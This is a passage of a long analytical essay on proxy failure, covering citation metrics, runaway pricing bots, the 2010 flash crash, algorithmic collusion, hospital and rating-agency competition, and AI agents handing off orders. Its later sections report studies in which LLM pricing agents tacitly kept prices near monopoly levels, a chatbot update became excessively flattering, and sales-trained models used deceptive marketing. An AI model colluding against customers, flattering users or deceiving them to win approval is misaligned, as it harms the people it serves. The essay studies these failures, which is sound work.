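Watve's main example of failure is type 2 diabetes, where he claims that a huge amount of research has brought no success in preventing the disease, curing it or reducing deaths. That goes too far, because large trials since 2015 have found that some newer drugs reduce deaths among patients who also have heart disease. The loop was also in full operation when physicists detected gravitational waves and when biologists developed COVID-19 vaccines within a year. Such successes show that metrics haven't stopped science, but we can't tell from them how much more it might have achieved without the metrics.

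The usual indicators can't be used to answer this, because the loop affects them too. Fire and Guestrin found that a smaller share of papers now goes uncited after five years. Research may have become more useful, but reference lists have also grown, and longer lists spread citations over more papers whether or not anyone finds those papers useful. Watve cites research showing that papers have become less "disruptive", meaning that later authors are less likely to cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. Longer reference lists could produce that result too.

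Citations are also a weak guide to whether a finding is sound. In psychology and related fields, *Citation counts and journal impact factors do not capture some indicators of research quality* found no meaningful relation between either metric and the number of statistical reporting errors, the strength of the evidence or whether results replicated, though its replication data were limited.

Replication tests the quality of research more directly than citation counts do. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration, a large group of psychologists, reported repeating 100 published studies. Statistically significant results had been claimed in 97 percent of the originals, but only 36 percent of the repeats found them. This revealed a serious problem in psychology, but it couldn't show a decline because nobody had run the same test on papers from 1960. To detect a trend, independent laboratories would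 have to repeat a random sample of new findings every few years. Doing this in Italy and a similar country before and after 2010 would have shown whether the reform harmed the research as well as the citations.

### Could anyone leave the loop alone?

Richardson compares science to a game in which five players each decide whether to put $10 into a pot. The pot grows by half, and all five share it equally. If everyone contributes, each makes a $5 profit. If one player keeps the $10, that player makes $12 and the others make $2 each. Whatever the others do, a player ends up $7 worse off by contributing than by keeping the money, although everyone does better if all contribute than if nobody does.

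A researcher who stops chasing citations is in a similar position, because rivals for the same job keep chasing them. Prestigious universities have more freedom. The University of Zurich stopped supplying data to one of the main world rankings in 2024, objecting that it encouraged universities to publish more papers instead of better ones. But a university may not fully control whether it is ranked. When Yale and Harvard withdrew their law schools from the *U.S. News* ranking in 2022, the magazine kept ranking them from public data, though it changed its formula after other schools withdrew too.

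Reforms of research assessment try to change many institutions at once. The San Francisco Declaration on Research Assessment, which began in 2012, asks them not to judge researchers by their journals' impact factors. The Leiden Manifesto, a set of principles for using metrics, recommends several indicators instead of one to make gaming harder. Baccini and colleagues doubt that using several indicators is enough. Italy used three and had a committee of experts make the final decision, but citations still shifted because candidates who missed the thresholds never reached the committee.

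Funders can stop using metrics more easily, since they don't need students or a high rank, but they would lose the time that metrics save. If a funder receives 200 applications and an expert needs three hours to read each applicant's three best papers, reading them all takes 600 hours. Reading only the papers of the 20 applicants with the most publications takes 60. A funder that pays for the other 540 hours can ignore publication counts, but the researchers it supports will still need high counts to get their next job unless that employer reads the papers too.

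## Trading and pricing algorithms that react to one another

Two pricing programs can complete a feedback loop in a day, while an extra citation can take years to go around the research loop. In the spring of 2011, Amazon listed two new copies of *The Making of a Fly*, an out-of-print work on developmental biology, for more than $1.7 million each, while used copies started at $35.54.

### Two sellers and a book about flies

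The biologist Michael Eisen, in *Amazon’s $23,698,655.93 book about flies*, describes how he watched the two prices climb until he found the pattern. Once a day, a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Several hours later, bordeebook set its own price at 1.270589 times profnath's. Each full round therefore multiplied both prices by

0.9983 × 1.270589 ≈ 1.268

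The prices rose about 27 percent a day, doubling roughly every three days. Bordeebook's price peaked on April 18 at $23,698,655.93. At that rate, a book that started at $135 would reach the peak price in about 51 days.

Neither rule would have raised prices without limit by itself. If the other seller's price had stayed at $100, profnath would have charged $99.83 indefinitely and bordeebook would have charged $127.06. Two sellers who both used profnath's rule would have lowered the price by about 0.3 percent a round.

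Each rule also made some business sense. Profnath presumably wanted to just undercut its rival. Eisen suspects that bordeebook didn't own a copy and planned to buy profnath's if anyone ordered it, so it needed a margin. Each seller used the other's price as a proxy for the book's value, and neither program compared that price with anything else. The day after the peak, profnath's price dropped to $106.23, presumably because someone had noticed, and bordeebook's followed it to $134.97.

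Prices are much safer if they also depend on something outside the loop. Suppose each of two sellers charges $10 plus half of the other's price. Both prices settle at $20. If a typing error then sets one price to $1,000, the other seller responds with $510, the first with $265, and so on back toward $20. An error dies out when each response is smaller than the change that prompted it, and grows when the responses are larger.

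### Selling by volume

On May 6, 2010, the day of the flash crash, a feedback loop formed around trading volume. A mutual fund company wanted to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, which are futures that track the S&P 500 index of US shares, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. The contracts were worth about $4.1 billion. According to *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), a report by staff of the CFTC and SEC, the two US market regulators, the company used a program that targeted sales equal to 9 percent of the contracts traded in the previous minute, regardless of price.

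A seller of that size needs liquidity, meaning enough willing buyers that its sales don't push the price down. Trading volume is a reasonable proxy for liquidity, because heavy trading usually means plenty of buyers. But volume also rises when traders pass the same contracts among themselves.

In *The Flash Crash* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues used records of every trade to identify 16 accounts that bought and sold very rapidly while holding few contracts. In the three days before the crash, these high-frequency traders had accounted for about a third of all volume. Yet together they never held more than about 4,000 contracts, so they could keep buying from the program only if they quickly sold to someone else. Each resale added to the volume, and higher volume made the program sell faster.

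A simplified calculation shows how strong this loop could become. Suppose other traders exchange 10,000 contracts a minute, and each contract the program sells changes hands h times within the minute, counting the original sale. If the program's sales settle at s contracts a minute, then

s = 0.09 × (10,000 + hs), so s = 900/(1 − 0.09h)

| Times each contract changes hands (h) | Contracts the program sells per minute |
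|---|---|
| 1 | 990 |
| 6 | 1,960 |
| 10 | 9,000 |
| 12 | Grows without limit |

The program sold much faster than it would have on a normal day. In the three days before the crash, traders exchanged about 5,900 contracts in an average minute. At nine percent of that volume, the program would have sold about 530 contracts a minute and taken more than two hours to finish. On May 6 it sold about 35,000 contracts in 13 minutes, or 2,700 a minute. Resale explains only part of the difference, because the market was already unusually volatile that afternoon.

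By 2:45 p.m., volume was no longer a good guide to liquidity. Trading was heavy, but buy orders had shrunk to fewer than 1,050 contracts, less than 1 percent of the number at the start of the day. The high-frequency traders had just sold about 2,000 contracts as the price fell further. An automatic safeguard then stopped trading for five seconds, during which traders could still place and cancel orders. An auction at the end of the pause set a new price. The price stabilized and soon began to recover. In Perrow's terms, the pause restored some slack to a tightly coupled market.

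The pause applied only to the futures market. Traders who were buying futures and selling shares at the same time, to profit from small price differences, had already carried the selling into the stock market, where falling prices set off automatic sell orders. In twenty minutes, more than 20,000 trades in over 300 shares and funds went through at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels. Most prices had returned to normal by 3:08. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in ‘flash crash’ probe* reports that regulators also suspected a mismatch between exchanges, some of which slowed trading while others carried on.

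Euromoney's *Securities trading* reported that not everyone accepts that the fund's program set off the crash. The program's 75,000 contracts were less than 2 percent of that day's volume. The data company Nanex argued that the program never placed orders that would execute immediately, but a later study, which Kirilenko and colleagues cite, found that half of its sell orders were of that kind.

Whatever started the fall, Kirilenko and colleagues found that the high-frequency traders responded to price changes during the crash just as they had on the previous three days. In an earlier version of the paper, they concluded that these traders contributed to the crash but did not cause it. The same way of trading did no obvious damage for three days but became harmful on the fourth, when far more contracts were for sale than these traders were willing to hold.

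### Funds that owned the same shares

Programs can also affect one another without watching each other. In the week of August 6, 2007, many hedge funds that chose shares with statistical models suffered unprecedented losses. One Goldman Sachs fund lost more than 30 percent. Khandani and Lo (2007), in *What Happened to the Quants in August 2007?*, argue that at least one large fund or trading desk had to sell its holdings quickly, perhaps because a lender demanded cash. The sales lowered the value of similar holdings at other funds, which put pressure on those funds to sell too.

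Borrowing makes this kind of crowding dangerous. Suppose a fund has $100 of its investors' money, borrows $700, and has a rule that it can hold no more than eight times its investors' money in shares. If the shares it holds fall by 2 percent, it loses $16. With $84 left, it can hold only $672 of shares, so it has to sell $112 of the $784 it still has, or about 14 percent. The losses grow with each round if sales like these push prices down by more than another 2 percent, and shrink if the drop is smaller. The real funds had also bet against some shares, and buying those shares back raised their prices, which added to the losses.

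A limit on borrowing would make a fund safer if no other fund followed the same rule. The trouble came from many funds holding similar shares, a form of shared error. The funds designed their models separately, but this did not protect them because the models selected similar shares.

This explanation is a hypothesis. Hedge funds keep their holdings secret, so Khandani and Lo inferred it from the funds' reported returns and from simulations of a typical strategy. In a later paper, Khandani and Lo (2011) used detailed trade records to estimate that the main sell-off lasted from the market's opening until 1 p.m. on August 6. They also found that traders who normally stand ready to buy began to withdraw on August 8. The strategies rebounded sharply on August 10, so a fund that could wait did much better than one that had to sell.

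### How close do many sellers come to one?

The book sellers' prices moved away from any sensible value. Pricing programs can also settle together at prices that benefit all the sellers at their customers' expense.

If two firms sell similar products, each can win customers by charging a little less, which keeps prices down. A single owner of both would charge more, because many customers who left one product would buy the other. Economists use these two outcomes to define the profit gain:

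Δ = (π − πᴺ)/(πᴹ − πᴺ)

π is the average profit per firm. πᴺ is the profit per firm when the firms compete only once and each sets its best price given the other's. πᴹ is the profit per firm when one owner sets both prices. The profit gain is 0 at the competitive outcome and 1 at the monopoly outcome, so it measures how close separate optimizers come to behaving like a single one.

*Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) uses this measure to study pricing programs in a simulated market. The table shows what the measure means in the paper's basic model, scaled to 100 potential buyers and products that cost $1 each to make. The middle row assumes that both firms charge the same steady price.

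| Profit gain | Price | Units each firm sells | Profit per firm | Total benefit to buyers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (competition) | $1.47 | 47 | $22 | $72 |
| 0.85 | $1.77 | 42 | $32 | $45 |
| 1 (one owner) | $1.92 | 36 | $34 | $33 |

At a profit gain of 0.85, the firms earn 85 percent of the extra profit a monopoly would bring, although the price has risen only two-thirds of the way to the monopoly level. Compared with competition, buyers lose about $26 and the two firms together gain about $19. This is proxy failure if profit is the proxy and buyers' benefit is the goal.

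The programs in the study used Q-learning, a simple form of trial-and-error learning. Each program keeps a table of estimates of the long-run profit from each possible price, given the last prices both firms charged. With 15 possible prices, the table has 3,375 entries. After each period, the program updates only the entry it just used, moving it partway toward the profit it received plus its estimate of future profit. It starts by choosing prices at random and gradually shifts to those with the highest estimates.

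Nobody told the programs to cooperate, and they could communicate only through their prices. Their average profit gain was still between 70 and 90 percent across a wide range of learning settings. They had learned to punish price cuts. If one program cut its price, the other cut its own for a while, and then both gradually returned to the high price. With a third or fourth firm, the profit gain was smaller but still substantial.

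High prices alone would not prove that pricing programs are colluding, because programs can also overcharge by mistake. Calvano and colleagues cite research on programs that don't account for their rivals and therefore underestimate how readily customers switch. If two such programs happen to raise their prices together, neither loses many customers, and both may estimate that customers are less sensitive to price than they are. A better program would correct that error, but it might also be more effective at punishing a rival that cuts its price.

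To tell the two explanations apart, Calvano and colleagues tested programs for which punishment could not work. Programs with no memory of past prices can't punish, and made only modest extra profits. When the researchers gave future profits much less weight in the programs, the profit gain fell from over 80 percent to 16 percent. Up to 12 of those 16 points could arise merely because the list of allowed prices skipped the exact competitive price.

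Programs that optimized only for immediate profit competed with each other, while those that also counted later profit learned to avoid competing because it would lower their future profits. The accumulation of many small optimizations therefore does not explain why the programs approached monopoly.

At typical settings, the programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is over 2,300 years at one price a day, or more than a year and a half at one price a minute. Prices began to rise much earlier, but a real market would have changed many times before the programs finished learning. A program that learns slowly is also costly to train, and a competitor may be able to exploit it.

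### Language models that fear a price war

Agents based on large language models need far less time. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two agents using OpenAI's GPT-4 compete for only 300 periods, less than a year at one price a day. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) points out that such models need no costly training for a particular market and can follow instructions in ordinary language, which makes them plausible candidates for setting real prices.

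Each period, an agent received its firm's costs, the recent history of prices, its own sales and profits, and its notes from the previous period. Its main instruction was to maximize long-run profit. The instructions did not mention cooperation or punishment, or that the competitor was a computer.

Fish and colleagues compared two versions of the instructions, with 21 runs of each. One told the agents not to do anything that would undermine profitability, and the other reminded them that charging less than a competitor usually means selling more. Both led to prices above the competitive level. With the first, profits came close to monopoly level, and prices were sometimes higher than a monopolist would choose. A manager could write either version without intending to fix prices, so a law against instructions to collude would not prevent these high prices.

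The agents may have kept prices high partly to avoid price wars. Only 239 of about 88,000 sentences in their notes mentioned a price war, but 221 of those were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. When Fish and colleagues rewound the simulations and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding a price war, the agent set substantially higher prices. The agents also tended to answer a price cut with cuts of their own, which faded over several periods, much like the punishments in the Q-learning study.

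Such agents may soon be common. Fish and colleagues report that several airlines, including Delta and Virgin Atlantic, have adopted generative AI pricing tools, and so has Xianyu, Alibaba's second-hand marketplace. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a published blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with Anthropic's Claude.

### Does it survive outside the laboratory?

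Real competitors rarely use identical software, which might make cooperation fragile. Calvano and colleagues found that once two programs had finished learning, even a very clever opponent could gain little by exploiting them. But the programs had learned by playing each other, and a new rival might not respond to punishment as they did.

The evidence so far on language models is less reassuring for customers. Fish and colleagues report in the 2026 version of their paper that prices stayed above the competitive level when the firms used different pricing agents, when demand for their products was unequal, and when they used the much newer GPT-5.2. These tests cover a small part of the variety in a real market, and in Q-learning studies, even telling the programs that lower prices bring more sales can change the outcome considerably.

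How much of the profit gain is due to the programs also depends on what would have happened without them. A gain of zero represents the competitive outcome, but human managers don't always compete that hard. Fish and colleagues describe a study in which managers with stronger cognitive skills preferred to keep prices high, while others undercut their rivals, started more price wars and earned less. If human managers in some market already achieve a profit gain of 0.4 and programs raise it to 0.85, the programs are responsible for only about half of the total.

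Data from German fuel stations avoid much of this problem, because researchers can compare the same stations before and after they begin using pricing software. Assad, Clark, Ershov and Xu (2024) found that where two stations competed, profit margins rose only if both had adopted the software, with no clear change if just one had. This comparison comes close to the four-case test for compounding, and the combined effect was larger than the sum of the separate ones. The researchers had to infer adoption from changes in how stations set prices, so the study provides little evidence about how the software works.

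Something similar may happen in financial trading. Fish and colleagues cite work by Dou, Goldstein and Ji (2024) showing that speculators who use Q-learning programs can sustain profits above the competitive level. Normally, traders with good information trade on it quickly, which moves the price closer to what the asset is worth. If they all hold back to keep their advantage, the price reflects less of what they know. It then becomes a worse proxy for value for everyone who relies on it, including lenders and pension funds.

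### Recovery to a bad price

The path of prices depends on how programs respond to a change. If each response is larger than the change before it, prices move further and further from where they started, as with the two book sellers. If the responses are smaller, prices return to their earlier level. Prices can also settle together at a high level if the programs store past prices, give weight to future profits and can punish a competitor that charges less.

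A regulator could test for runaway prices by changing one price slightly in a simulation and measuring the responses. But a market that passes this test can still be harmful. When one of the Q-learning programs cut its price, prices later returned to their previous level, close to the monopoly price. A market's tendency to correct disturbances can prevent a crash, but it can also stop competition from lowering high prices.

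The remedies therefore differ. A five-second pause helped in 2010 because it gave buyers time to return, but it wouldn't lower a high price that two firms' programs had settled on, since both programs would resume where they left off. A marketplace could instead make price cuts more rewarding, for example by showing buyers the sellers that have just lowered their prices. If a cut brings in enough extra customers right away, the threat of later punishment may no longer deter it.

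## Does competition remove bad proxies or reward them?

Shoppers can see a price before they buy, so a seller who charges less has a good chance of winning customers. They often can't see how safe a hospital is or whether a credit rating is accurate, so hospitals and rating agencies compete on whatever customers can see. The argument that markets remove firms with bad proxies therefore depends on what customers know and want.

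Competition corrects a bad proxy when whoever chooses among the competitors can see the underlying goal and wants it met. It rewards gaming when the chooser sees only the proxy or benefits from a false score.

### How many customers have to notice?

Suppose a clinic earns $10 on each patient and could save another $2 by cutting a corner that doesn't affect its published waiting times. If a share v of its patients notice and go elsewhere, cutting the corner pays only when

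(1 − v) × 12 > 10, so v < 1/6

The clinic loses money on the cut if more than one patient in six notices it. Patients who notice and leave protect those who don't notice, provided the clinic can't tell the two groups apart. If there is no other clinic nearby, the cut is profitable no matter how many patients notice, because they can't leave.

If a price war reduces the clinic's earnings to $2 a patient, losing a patient costs it less than before, so cutting quality is profitable unless at least half of its patients notice. If the clinic loses money on every patient, it has no financial reason to attract any. Competition on price can therefore weaken a firm's reason to protect quality, even though it gives customers more places to go.

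### English hospitals under two sets of rules

England's National Health Service (NHS), which pays for hospital care out of taxes, has introduced competition between hospitals twice, with different rules.

| | 1990s | After 2006 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the hospital | Local buyers, through bulk contracts | Patients, with advice from their family doctors |
| Price | Bargained | Fixed nationally for each treatment |
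| Information about quality | Very little | Published figures, including death and infection rates |
| Heart-attack deaths where hospitals had more rivals | Fell more slowly | Fell faster in two studies, with no clear difference in a third |

In *Competition and quality*, Propper, Burgess and Gossage (2008) studied the first period, when hospitals competed mainly on price. Competition shortened waiting times but was associated with higher death rates from heart attacks. Propper and colleagues conclude that hospitals in competitive areas let unmeasured quality slip to improve the waiting times that buyers could see.

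The timing supports a link between competition and higher death rates. The government introduced competition in 1991, promoted it until 1995 and discouraged it after 1997. *Competition and Quality* (Propper, Burgess and Gossage, 2003), a working-paper version, finds that the gap in death rates between the most and least competitive areas was widest around 1995. Over the whole period, the harm associated with competition more than offset the gains from better medical technology, which Hospital Healthcare (2008) puts at 7 percent.

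However, people having a heart attack don't shop around for a hospital. A hospital could have neglected emergency care while improving the services that buyers did compare, so overall quality might still have risen.

From 2006, patients who needed planned treatment could choose among at least four hospitals, and from 2008 among any qualified provider. *Death by Market Power* (Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper, 2013) found that heart-attack mortality fell more between the financial years 2003/4 and 2007/8 at hospitals with more rivals. An earlier version of the study also found shorter hospital stays and no increase in spending.

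Cooper, Gibbons and colleagues (2011) reached a similar result using individual patient records in *Does Hospital Competition Save Lives?*. After the reform, heart-attack mortality fell 0.31 percentage points a year faster where competition was one standard deviation stronger. The average death rate was 13.82 percent.

Cooper and colleagues think family doctors were the reason competition improved care. A patient seldom has the same operation twice, but a doctor sees many patients come back from the same hospitals and can learn which hospitals do good work. That would satisfy the visible-goal condition for planned surgery. Heart-attack care also improved, and they suggest this was because competition led to better management throughout the hospital.

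Mordoh (2011), in *Critical Review of the Quality and Competition Measures*, doubts this explanation. The main evidence for it is a survey by Bloom and others, in which three extra rivals were associated with better management and a 6 percent reduction in heart-attack mortality. But just over half of the answers came from cardiology departments, and Mordoh sees no clear way for competition over planned surgery to change how those departments were run. Heart-attack mortality is also only a proxy for hospital quality. Its correlation with overall hospital mortality was 0.33 in Cooper's data and about 0.2 in Gaynor's.

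### Did the second reform really save lives?

Hospitals with many rivals are mostly in cities, so anything else that improved heart care in cities after 2006 could look like an effect of competition. Cooper and colleagues report that urban density doesn't explain their result. The mix of patients may also have changed, which could affect death rates because some kinds of heart attack are much deadlier than others.

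Moscelli, Gravelle and colleagues (2018), in *Heterogeneous effects of patient choice and hospital competition on mortality*, took account of these kinds and followed patients for longer, from 2002 to early 2011. The reform had no statistically significant effect on average mortality among 288,279 heart-attack patients aged 35 to 74, or among stroke patients. It reduced hip-fracture mortality by 0.62 percentage points, compared with an average of 3.5 percent, but the confidence interval runs from 0.01 to 1.22 points, so the true effect could be large or almost nothing.

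The hip-fracture result is plausible because surgeons usually treat a fracture by replacing the hip, often in the department that also does planned replacements. Yet planned replacements seem to have got worse. Moscelli, Gravelle and Siciliani (2021), in *Hospital competition and quality for non‐emergency patients in the English NHS*, found that after the reform, public hospitals with more rivals reduced the quality of hip and knee replacements and made patients wait longer. This is some evidence against the visible-goal condition, because these patients could choose their hospital and had more information than before.

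Moscelli and colleagues think the likely reason is the price, since hospitals lost more money on these operations than on other treatments. If the NHS pays £5,000 for an operation that costs £5,500, a hospital loses £500 on each patient it wins from a rival, so having a visible goal doesn't help.

In a similar comparison in California, Gowrisankaran and Town found that competition for patients with private managed-care insurance reduced deaths from heart attacks, while competition for patients on Medicare, the public program for older Americans, increased them. They suggested that Medicare paid hospitals there too little for treating heart attacks.

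The two English reforms therefore fit the visible-goal condition only if we add that serving another customer well must be profitable. We can't tell from them how much each condition matters, because the government changed the prices, the information and who did the choosing at about the same time. The evidence that competition did harm in the 1990s looks stronger than the evidence that it saved heart-attack patients after 2006.

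### Customers who want a false score

A company selling a bond benefits if a rating agency overrates the bond, whereas a patient doesn't benefit from a surgeon's mistake. The company also chooses and pays the agency.

For years two agencies, Moody's and Standard & Poor's, dominated the credit rating business. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines how their ratings of companies and corporate bonds changed as a third agency, Fitch, gained market share in different industries. Where Fitch's share was larger, the two older agencies gave higher ratings. Those ratings were also less closely correlated with the interest rates investors demanded, and worse at predicting default.

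However, Fitch's growth wasn't random, and it may have been fastest in industries that differed in other ways. When Bae, Kang and Wang re-examined the link between Fitch's market share and higher ratings in 2015, it disappeared once they accounted for lasting differences between industries.

The entry of Egan-Jones, a rating agency paid by investors, gives better reason to think that the customer's interest matters. Investors lose money when a rating is too high. Xia (2014), in *Can investor-paid credit rating agencies improve the information quality of issuer-paid rating agencies?*, found that after Egan-Jones began to cover a company, Standard & Poor's ratings of that company responded more to its credit risk. Egan-Jones chose which companies to cover, so this isn't an experiment either. But in both studies, after a newcomer challenged an established agency, the ratings moved in the direction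 the newcomer's customers would have wanted.

Drivers have a similar interest in a false result on an emissions test, since they want to pass and other people breathe most of the exhaust. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analyzed 28 million tests at more than 11,000 American testing stations. Stations with more rivals nearby passed cars at considerably higher rates and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they had failed.

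More lenient stations might have opened in places with many other stations, or drivers there might have had cleaner cars. Cleaner cars would explain the higher pass rates, but not why customers whose cars failed were more likely to leave.

Bennett and colleagues expect this problem to be worse where rules restrict prices, because inspection stations can't win customers by charging less. Fixed prices push firms to compete on quality as their customers understand it, which means good care to someone who needs an operation but a lenient inspector to someone whose car pollutes too much.

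### Taking the choice away from the polluter

If the customer's interest corrupts the score, changing who chooses and pays should make the score more accurate. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) tested this in Gujarat, India. Factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution and report it to the state regulator. Each factory picked and paid its own auditor, so auditors who reported honestly risked losing work.

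In their ordinary reports, auditors found that 7 percent of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the figure at 59 percent.

The experiment covered 473 factories over two years. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other technicians repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid these auditors for accuracy. Auditors working under the new rules were about 80 percent less likely than the others to report a violating factory as compliant.

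The factories then cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations, with most of the reduction at the worst polluters. This matters because more accurate reports alone would have fixed the proxy without reducing pollution. Duflo and colleagues measured pollution in a separate survey, so the finding doesn't depend on the auditors' reports.

Random assignment makes this the most convincing study of the group, but it tested several changes together. The central payment might have achieved little without the repeat measurements, and the fee was higher than most auditors usually earned. The results also depended on a regulator willing to punish violations. A government that reformed the audit market but ignored the reports might get accurate numbers without any drop in pollution.

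### Which institutions meet the condition?

The table applies these findings to several services. Its last column is a prediction.

| Service | Who can go elsewhere | Can they see the goal? | Do they gain from a false score? | Likely effect of more rivals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone support | Customers | Yes, they know whether it solved the problem | No | Better service |
| Planned surgery | Patients and their doctors | Partly, and often only afterwards | No | Better care if the price covers the cost |
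| School grades | Families | Partly | Yes, when universities rely on grades | Higher grades for the same work |
| Credit ratings paid for by the seller | The seller of the bond | Often better than anyone else | Yes | Higher ratings for the same risk |
| Police crime statistics | Nobody | Rarely | Police and politicians may | None, because there is no market |

Families and bond sellers may understand the goal and still prefer the inflated score. Several steps in the chain of mortgage sales before 2008 had the same weakness.

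Even where the condition holds, the market selection argument depends on failing hospitals closing, which the hospital studies hardly observed. Alchian's travelers dropped out when they ran out of gas, but governments are reluctant to close hospitals. Bloom and others used this reluctance to measure competition, since English hospitals were less likely to close where the governing party had a small majority. The studies mostly show how existing hospitals responded to rivals. Mordoh points out that researchers have largely neglected hospitals opening and closing, although many of the expected benefits of competition come from this.

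### AI products and the people who rate them

Users of AI products can immediately tell whether an answer is clear and friendly, but they can find it much harder to judge whether it is true or good for them.

Chatbot Arena, a popular leaderboard, shows users two anonymous answers and asks which is better. In 2025, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues) reported that Meta had privately tested 27 versions of its models there before releasing Llama 4. If 27 equally good versions each got a rating with a random error, typically 10 points, the highest rating would be about 20 points too high. New votes after the release would correct that error, but not a preference for a pleasing style. Meta first entered a version of Llama 4 that it had tuned for conversation, which ranked second. The publicly released version later ranked around thirtieth.

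Pleasing answers can also harm the people who prefer them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), people talked to a chatbot about personal conflicts. Those given a flattering chatbot became less willing to repair the relationship, yet they rated its answers more highly and were more willing to use it again. A company competing for ratings or repeat visits would have a reason to make its chatbot flatter users.

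Users do sometimes notice the effects of a bad proxy. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model within days because it had become excessively flattering. The company said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that users who tried the update before its release had seemed to like it. Public complaints led OpenAI to correct an obvious failure that the ratings had not revealed, but a slightly flattering model might not have provoked complaints.

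*Moloch's Bargain* (El and Zou, 2025) comes closer to measuring the trade-off. After El and Zou trained language models to win over simulated customers, sales rose by 6.3 percent and deceptive marketing by 14 percent. Real customers might catch more of the deception or stop buying after being misled once.

None of these studies varies both the number of rivals and what the chooser can see, so none can settle the question. An online marketplace for AI tax advice could run an experiment that varies both. It would show customers in randomly chosen regions how often each product's advice passed an independent audit, and show customers elsewhere only star ratings. It would also vary the number of products offered in each region and let developers adapt their products to each region. Auditors would then check the advice on cases that neither customers nor developers had seen.

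If more rivals made the advice more accurate where customers saw the audits and less accurate where they saw only stars, that would be strong evidence for the visible-goal condition. If accuracy improved in both groups, reputation would have a larger effect than the condition allows, and Alchian's argument would be stronger than it looks here. If accuracy fell in both groups even though good advice was profitable, showing people the goal would not be enough to make competition promote it.

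## What is lost when AI agents deal with each other across organizations

Competition protects customers best when they look closely at what they are buying. If the customer and the seller both leave a purchase to AI agents, the agents can agree on a sale that nobody at either organization has looked at. Companies are already preparing for agents to deal with each other. *Magentic Marketplace*, a Microsoft study (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025), points to standards that Google has launched for agents to message one another and make payments.

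### One order of snack bars

Suppose a school orders 60 boxes of its usual snack bars from a wholesaler that has run out of them. The sales clerk finds another bar at the same price and is about to send it when she sees that it contains almonds. The school's usual brand is nut-free, so she phones to ask whether that matters. The school's buyer says a pupil has a severe allergy and turns the bars down. The clerk then finds 20 boxes of the usual brand at another branch and delivers them, although the order is now below the wholesaler's minimum. On Friday she tells her manager that three schools have refused almond bars this month, and the wholesaler starts stocking more of the nut-free ones.

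Between them, the clerk and the buyer noticed a problem, asked about it, refused a bad offer, made an exception and reported back. They earn little credit for any of this on their organizations' metrics. If the wholesaler measures the share of each order it fills, sending 60 boxes of almond bars would have scored better than sending 20 boxes of the right ones.

Now suppose two agents handle the order. The school's agent has a product code, a $900 limit and a Monday deadline. The wholesaler's agent has instructions to fill as many orders as it can. It offers the almond bars as a substitute, and the school's agent accepts within seconds.

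| What people do at a handoff | What can happen between two agents | How to rebuild it |
|---|---|---|
| Notice that something is wrong | The almond bars match the category, price and date, so the sale goes through | State the allergy in the order and have the agent check the ingredients |
| Ask why | Neither agent asks, because a question delays the sale | Let agents put questions to a named person, and don't count the delay against them |
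| Refuse | The school's agent has a task to complete, and an empty delivery counts as a failure | Count a justified refusal as a success, and block forbidden purchases automatically |
| Make an exception | The wholesaler's agent has no authority to waive the minimum order | Allow small waivers and send larger ones to a person |
| Carry news back | Both systems record a completed sale | Record what the buyer first asked for, and have someone read the mismatches |

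The agents failed because neither received the reason for the order. A current AI model is probably intelligent enough to object at once if it has the allergy and the ingredients in front of it. The clerk didn't know the reason either, but she guessed that there might be one and knew whom to call.

People can also refuse to work on something harmful, so a company that wants to do it currently has to find people who are willing. Kulveit and colleagues expect that harmful industries could easily hire competent AI workers instead.

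### How much of a request survives a chain?

An order may pass through more than two agents. The school's agent might use a purchasing service's agent, which contacts the wholesaler's agent, which instructs a warehouse's. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* gives a simple model of what happens to a request along the way. If each handoff keeps the original intent with probability 1 − e, the chance that the intent is lost after k handoffs is

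1 − (1 − e)ᵏ

If 3 percent of requests lose their intent at each handoff, about 14 percent will have lost it after five handoffs and 26 percent after ten. The 3 percent figure is hypothetical.

Like Critch's example of a million small shortfalls, the model assumes that nobody repairs a failure. It also assumes that each handoff fails independently. The results depend heavily on both assumptions.

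| Handoffs | Independent losses, no repair | Half of the losses at each handoff repaired | All agents misread the same 3% of requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 1.5% | 3% |
| 5 | 14.1% | 7.3% | 3% |
| 10 | 26.3% | 14.0% | 3% |

The last column could describe ten agents that all run on one AI model. The chain loses no more requests than a single agent would, but when it loses one, later agents are unlikely to notice. The formula also treats intent as either kept or lost, but a school that receives a third of the right bars has lost only part of what it wanted.

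Rong He (2026), in *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield*, used 1,012 records of AI agents working in teams, which earlier researchers had labeled for coordination failures, to estimate the loss at each handoff. About one in sixteen instructions from one agent to another went off target. Compounded, that rate gives a loss of 27 percent after five handoffs and 47 percent after ten. Counting only derailed tasks and ignored input as failures lowers the estimate to 2.3 percent per handoff.

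The same records give the formula only limited support. Among the three systems with the most records, those with more handoffs did not fail more often, as they should have if handoffs were the main problem. Their typical counts were 4, 14 and 17 handoffs, and they had coordination failures in 63, 62 and 60 percent of their runs. He's explanation is that some systems fail often regardless of the number of handoffs. Within one system, runs with more handoffs clearly did fail more often, and most of the support for the formula comes from that system. Even there, failure may cause some of the extra handoffs, because agents that have gone wrong tend to repeat themselves and exchange more messages.

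All of these agents worked inside a single system. Handoffs between companies could be worse, because the two sides don't share records and may want different things, or better, because contracts and invoices require both sides to write down what they agreed.

### Taking the first offer

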